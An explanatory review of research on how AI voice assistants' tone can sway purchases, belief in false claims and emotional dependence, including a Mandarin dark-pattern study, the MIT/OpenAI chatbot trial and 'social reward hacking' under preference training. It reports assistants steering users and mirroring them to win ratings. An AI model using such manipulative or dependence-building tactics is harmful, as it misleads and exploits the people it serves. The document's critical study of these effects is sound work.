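The Oxford study is a serious objection to relying on separate labels alone. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to change only the manner of the training replies and checked a sample of the rewrites, yet the resulting models made different claims. A speech-to-speech model that learns a warmer delivery from accurate replies could change in the same way. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, rewarding warmth and accuracy together or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists.

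Accuracy is also much easier to reward when a program can look up the answer, such as whether an airline owes compensation for a storm. On questions where it can't, such as whether the caller was right to shout at the check-in clerk, people gave higher ratings to replies that took their side.

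## Can an assistant's tone of voice change what people buy, believe or depend on?

An assistant can influence people without flattery or false claims. For example, it could read every customer the same product list but sound most confident about the item its owner wants to sell. In *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of influence with a synthetic female voice speaking Mandarin. They treat such influence as a dark pattern, a design that steers people toward choices that benefit the designer.

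The 36 participants used a website that imitated a voice assistant. In the shopping tasks, it recommended products, urged people to buy, and discouraged returns and bad reviews. In the question-answering tasks, it presented false claims about politics, climate and health. The voice was authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent or uncertain, at normal or exaggerated intensity. For comparison, a neutral version sounded like an ordinary commercial assistant.

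In some tasks, participants chose among several options, including the target. In others, they rated their willingness to buy or their trust in a claim on a seven-point scale. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | Style | Neutral voice | Styled voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target product | Authoritative, exaggerated | 2.9% | 61.7% |
| Choosing the target answer | Authoritative | 22.7% | 77.3% |
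| Choosing the target answer | Emotional | 27.2% | 81.8% |
| Choosing the target answer | Friendly | 34.8% | 55.9% |
| Willingness to buy | Emotional | 3.12 | 3.76 |
| Trust in a false claim | Emotional | 4.97 | 5.20 |
| Trust in a false claim | Friendly | 4.91 | 4.42 |
| Trust in a false claim | Urgent | 4.78 | 3.85 |

The friendly and urgent voices made people trust false claims less, and one participant said an overly friendly voice resembled a sales pitch. So the voice people find pleasant isn't always the one that influences them most. A developer who rewards a voice for sales would probably arrive at the most persuasive tone, while rewarding it for warmth might never lead there.

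### The 2,027.6% increase

The paper's summary reports an effect of "up to +2027.6%". This is the rise in choices of the target product, divided by the starting value:

(61.7 − 2.9) / 2.9 ≈ 20.3

In the question-answering task, the authoritative voice raised the target's share by 54.6 percentage points, almost as much as the 58.8 points in shopping. But the share started at 22.7%, so the relative increase was only 240.5%.

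The paper doesn't give counts, but the shopping percentages are consistent with 1 choice of the target out of 34 with the neutral voice, 12 with the normal authoritative voice and 21 with the exaggerated one. If those counts are right, one more person choosing the target with the neutral voice would have lowered the headline figure to 950%.

The conditions also differed in wording, because Zhang and colleagues made small changes to suit each voice. Wording can have a large effect by itself. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a text-chat experiment, 2,012 people chose among five books, and the share who picked a sponsored book ranged from 22.4% to 61.1% across conditions.

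The neutral results for choosing an answer range from 22.7% to 34.8%, depending on the style they were compared with. Because the voice was neutral each time, some of the differences in the table must come from the items, the participants or chance. If the assistant read only the target in a special voice, the target would also have stood out from the other options, whatever the tone.

It is hard to say which property of the voice mattered. The friendly voice was meant to have a raised pitch, but at normal intensity it averaged 225 Hz, below the neutral voice's 248 Hz and close to the exaggerated authoritative voice's 222 Hz. The friendly and authoritative versions also had the same measured speaking rate. Their different effects may come from timbre, intonation or the wording.

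In a preliminary test, 24 listeners identified the style correctly 72.2% of the time but could tell normal from exaggerated intensity only 55.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a voice can influence people who don't notice how strong its style is. That is possible, but listeners could barely hear the difference that supposedly caused the jump from 35.3% to 61.7%, which is a reason for caution about that result.

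### How much can 36 people show?

The count was 1 out of 34 for the neutral voice (95% interval about 0.5% to 15%) and 21 out of 34 for the exaggerated authoritative one (45% to 76%). The intervals are far apart, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The study is good evidence that a change in delivery, with slight changes in wording, can strongly affect choices on a simulated shopping site, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of the effect's size.

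The study also can't show who is susceptible. Zhang and colleagues conclude that demographics made little difference, but they recruited participants through personal contacts, and nearly all were in their early twenties. Nobody spent their own money on the products.

*The Sound of Persuasion* tested a different property of the voice, its gender, in a much larger experiment. AI agents spoke by phone with 4,300 people and tried to change their views on a political topic. The agents had the same instructions, but some had a male voice and others a female one. Overall, the voice's gender made no difference to how persuasive the agents were, but female voices were less persuasive when they took positions that conflicted with gender stereotypes.

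This study shows that an obvious change of voice can have no average effect in a real conversation, and that the effect can depend on whether the voice fits the message. It isn't a failed replication of the Mandarin study, because it didn't vary the agents' authority or warmth, and political opinions may be harder to shift than a choice between unfamiliar products.

### Is speech more persuasive than text?

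OpenAI tested the persuasiveness of GPT-4o before releasing its voice mode in 2024. News Arena India reported that AI audio clips shifted political opinions 78% as much as human audio clips did, and that AI voice conversations were 65% as effective as human ones. OpenAI rated the risk of persuasion as low for voice and medium for text.

These ratings don't show that speech persuades less than text. OpenAI compared the voice with human speakers and the text with professional human writing, so the voice could score lower than the text just because the speakers were more persuasive than the writers. A direct test would randomly assign people to read or hear the same arguments.

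The effects of the voice also faded quickly. A week later, the effect size was 0.8% for AI conversations and −0.72% for audio clips, according to The Siasat Daily's *Latest AI model poses ‘medium risk’ for political persuasion via text*. Text conversations had more lasting effects in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), where 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect on political opinions remained after a month. The two studies used different topics and methods, so the difference may have nothing to do with speech.

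An AI may be less persuasive in speech than in text because it can't speak a page of facts in a few seconds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations and found that AI's advantage over expert persuaders came from delivering a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. A voice assistant may lose part of this advantage, but it can also sound confident or caring in a way that text can't. These experiments don't show which effect is larger.

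In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a text conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message. If the same is true of speech, tests with recorded clips will underestimate how persuasive an assistant can be when it can answer objections.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

Dependence on an assistant develops over weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

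Both voice groups used the same model and the same two voices, one male and one female. Only the written instructions differed. They told the engaging version to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating", to express its feelings openly and to reflect the user's emotions when that felt right. They told the neutral version to be "formal, composed, and efficient", and to keep a neutral tone whatever the user's emotional state. These instructions changed the words as well as the sound, so the trial compared whole personalities and did not test tone of voice alone.

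The text chatbot received neither instruction and used ChatGPT's default personality. An automatic classifier found empathy in 47% of its messages, compared with 43% of the engaging voice's and 29% of the neutral voice's. Any difference in outcomes between text and voice users could therefore be due to the amount of empathy they received rather than the medium.

Participants filled in questionnaires about loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The dependence questionnaire included statements such as "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot". The problematic-use questionnaire asked about problems such as lost sleep and failed attempts to cut down.

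### Why voice looked better at equal time

The table shows the estimated differences at the end of the trial, in points on each scale, adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, age, gender and each person's earlier score. Negative numbers indicate better outcomes.

| Outcome | Neutral voice vs text | Engaging voice vs text | Each standard deviation of extra daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
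| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

All these differences are statistically significant, but they are very small. The loneliness score averages eight questions, so a difference of 0.04 is equivalent to one person in three changing one answer by one step. The largest difference between voice and text, 0.11 for dependence, is about 0.15 standard deviations.

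The adjustment for time is also a problem. People assigned to text spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with the chatbot, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the engaging one. If a voice makes people talk longer and longer use makes them more dependent, the extra dependence is an effect of the voice, but comparing people with equal use leaves it out.

Suppose one standard deviation of daily use is three minutes. The engaging voice's extra 1.81 minutes would then predict

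(1.81 / 3) × 0.10 ≈ 0.06

points of additional dependence, which would cancel just over half of its 0.11-point advantage. This assumes that longer use causes dependence, which the trial can't establish because participants decided for themselves how long to talk. Lonely or dependent people may simply have talked more.

The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after people had spent a week with their assigned chatbot, then adjusted the final scores for that first measurement. If a voice made people more dependent in the first few days, this adjustment would also remove some of that effect.

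### Why the neutral voice looked worse with heavy use

Fang and colleagues also tested whether the difference between voice and text changed with daily use. For each extra standard deviation of use, the neutral voice's score for problematic use rose by 0.03 points more than the text chatbot's. Together with its 0.03-point advantage at average use, this gives a rough formula for the gap between the two, where d is the number of standard deviations above average use:

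−0.03 + 0.03d

The neutral voice is slightly better than text at average use, equal to it at one standard deviation above average, and 0.03 points worse at two standard deviations above. Heavy users of the neutral voice also had less contact with other people than heavy users of text did.

One possible explanation is that a cold assistant frustrates people who come to it for support. According to the classifier's labels, the neutral voice failed to offer support in 12.6% of its messages, compared with 8.3% for the engaging voice. But the engaging voice ignored the user's boundaries, for instance by failing to notice discomfort, in 14.2% of its messages, compared with 3.2% for text. Another possibility is that the people who chose to spend a long time with a formal voice differed from heavy text users from the start.

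The voice's gender may have mattered more than its personality. People whose assistant had a voice of the opposite gender ended the trial with loneliness scores 0.17 points higher and dependence scores 0.16 points higher. Because the voices were randomly assigned, this result is more credible than most of the trial's exploratory findings. But the researchers tested many characteristics, and some will appear to matter by chance.

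### What the trial leaves out

Participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and had slightly less contact with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so these changes could have come from the season or the holidays. It can compare the three versions of ChatGPT with each other, but it can't show whether any of them made people lonelier or more sociable than they would otherwise have been.

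Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 61% didn't complete the study or didn't meet its requirements. Each of the nine combinations of chatbot and topic ended with at least 99 people, but the people who left one combination could have differed from those who left another. The researchers also excluded anyone who skipped the daily task for three days in a row, so the results describe people who were paid $100 to use a chatbot and kept using it.

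Most participants were never close to dependence. The average score after the first week was 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1. An average could miss serious harm to a few participants.

### How people use voice outside a trial

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) covers real users as well as the trial. The researchers ran automatic classifiers on more than three million conversations to look for emotional signs such as affection, loneliness or requests for support, without anyone reading the conversations. They also surveyed 4,076 users and followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode for up to three months.

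In an initial sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, most of these signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice as in text. In the trial, however, text conversations were more emotional. The results probably differ because real users choose voice and text for different purposes, perhaps text for a work document and voice for an evening chat, while the trial's participants couldn't choose. The real-world difference therefore doesn't show that voice makes people emotional.

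Emotional use was concentrated in a small group. Even among heavy voice users, most rarely or never showed a given sign of it, while a few showed it in more than half of their conversations. Over time, the rates stayed level or fell for most users but rose for a minority. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the assistant or events in those people's lives caused the increases.

The trial had a similar group, the tenth of participants who used ChatGPT most. They became significantly more dependent and had less contact with other people. More of them had been assigned the engaging voice with a free choice of topic than any other combination. So even if an engaging voice does no harm when usage time is equal, it may lead more people to become heavy users.

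### What raters can't tell from a clip

Phang and colleagues use the term "social reward hacking" for a system that exploits social cues, such as mirroring, to get better preference ratings. Ordinary preference collection is poorly suited to detecting it because raters only hear two short clips and pick the one they like. They don't buy anything on the assistant's advice, learn whether its claim was false or use it every night for a month.

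A rubric that rewards empathy has the same limitation, since it describes a good reply rather than what happens to the person who receives it. Suppose an airline tests two voices for selling travel insurance. With made-up numbers, the results for 1,000 callers to each voice might be:

| Result | Calm voice | Confident voice |
|---|---|---|
| Callers who rate the call highly | 700 | 760 |
| Callers who buy insurance | 200 | 300 |
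| Buyers who are still glad a month later | 160 | 170 |
| Buyers who regret it | 40 | 130 |

The confident voice gets higher ratings and sells more, but 90 of its 100 extra buyers later regret the purchase. A reward model trained on the ratings would score the confident voice higher, and one trained on sales would do so by a wider margin.

Rare harm is even harder to detect. If one user in a hundred is prone to becoming dependent on a voice, a panel of 20 raters has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of including no such person. Even if the panel includes one, a 20-second clip won't make them dependent.

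Longer tests help only in part. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026) reports that people strongly preferred the new voice models now used in ChatGPT to Advanced Voice Mode when they compared them in conversations of 5 to 10 minutes. A test of this length can detect annoying interruptions, which a single clip can't, but it measures how pleasant the conversation is, not whether the person is better off a month later.

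### Tests that could catch the harm

To isolate the effect of tone, researchers can have the assistant read the same words in several voices at the same loudness. Each product should be the target for some participants and an alternative for others, so that an unpopular product can't distort the result. Participants should spend real money, or at least choose something they get to keep.

Such a test needs far more than 36 people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25% in the share of people who buy, researchers would need about 1,100 people for each voice. A small study would probably miss an increase of that size, even though it would matter to a shop with a million customers.

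A week or a month after the purchase, researchers could describe the product and its price in plain text and ask whether the person would buy it again. For beliefs, they could ask people to rate a claim before the conversation, straight afterwards and a month later. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* used follow-ups of this kind to distinguish lasting changes of opinion from temporary ones.

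Some later behaviour is a poor measure because the assistant can influence it. Fewer returns might mean that customers were happier, but in the Mandarin study, one of the assistant's aims was to discourage returns. Someone other than the assistant should therefore do the follow-up.

Studying dependence requires a longer trial that randomly assigns people to one of several voices or to no chatbot, with the voices using the same words as far as possible. Researchers should measure dependence before anyone uses the assistant and report the overall difference between groups before adjusting for time. They should also report results for the heaviest users separately, since these can be hidden in averages.

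These results would be too slow and too few to train a generator directly. A rater can compare dozens of clips in an hour, while a follow-up a month later yields a single answer. Developers could still use the follow-up results to decide whether to release a voice that had won the short comparisons. They could also collect immediate and delayed ratings from a few thousand people and check which vocal qualities people like at first but regret later.

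### What the rules say

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned certain AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique is meant to distort people's behaviour, or does distort it, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

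The ban requires significant harm, so it doesn't cover many of the cases in this section. An assistant that uses an authoritative voice to sell someone a slightly worse kettle probably doesn't break it, although EU consumer law separately prohibits misleading and aggressive sales practices. The case is much stronger if the assistant uses that voice to persuade a patient to stop taking a necessary medicine. According to the Act's preamble, ordinary lawful advertising isn't harmful manipulation in itself.

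A voice that became manipulative through preference training is harder to classify. The Act covers effects as well as aims, so a company isn't exempt just because it says it meant no harm. But the word "purposefully" leaves room to argue over whether the Act covers a tone that nobody designed and that emerged because raters liked it.

Article 5 also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely. It doesn't mention loneliness, so a regulator would have to show that a lonely user fits one of those categories or rely on the general ban.

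OpenAI's published rules on voice deal mainly with identity, harmful content and attachment. ChatGPT uses a fixed set of voices and has safeguards against imitating real people. The system can interrupt an unsafe reply, play a safety message or end the conversation. OpenAI has also promised to monitor emotional reliance over the longer term. Its launch announcement and safety report for GPT-Live set no limit on using an authoritative or emotional tone to influence a purchase, although testers looked for scams and manipulation.

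OpenAI tests for emotional reliance by checking whether a model's replies break the company's policy on unhealthy dependence or attachment. This measures what the assistant says, not whether users become dependent. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) states that its evaluations normally scored only the text of spoken answers, so a manipulative tone with acceptable words would have passed.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports results from two versions of the reliance test, both built from difficult cases and scored so that higher is better. On artificial prompts, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.91, up from 0.72 for Advanced Voice Mode. On recordings from real users, it scored 0.82, compared with 0.88 for Advanced Voice Mode, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI notes that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and that users may keep pushing the model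 toward an unsafe reply.
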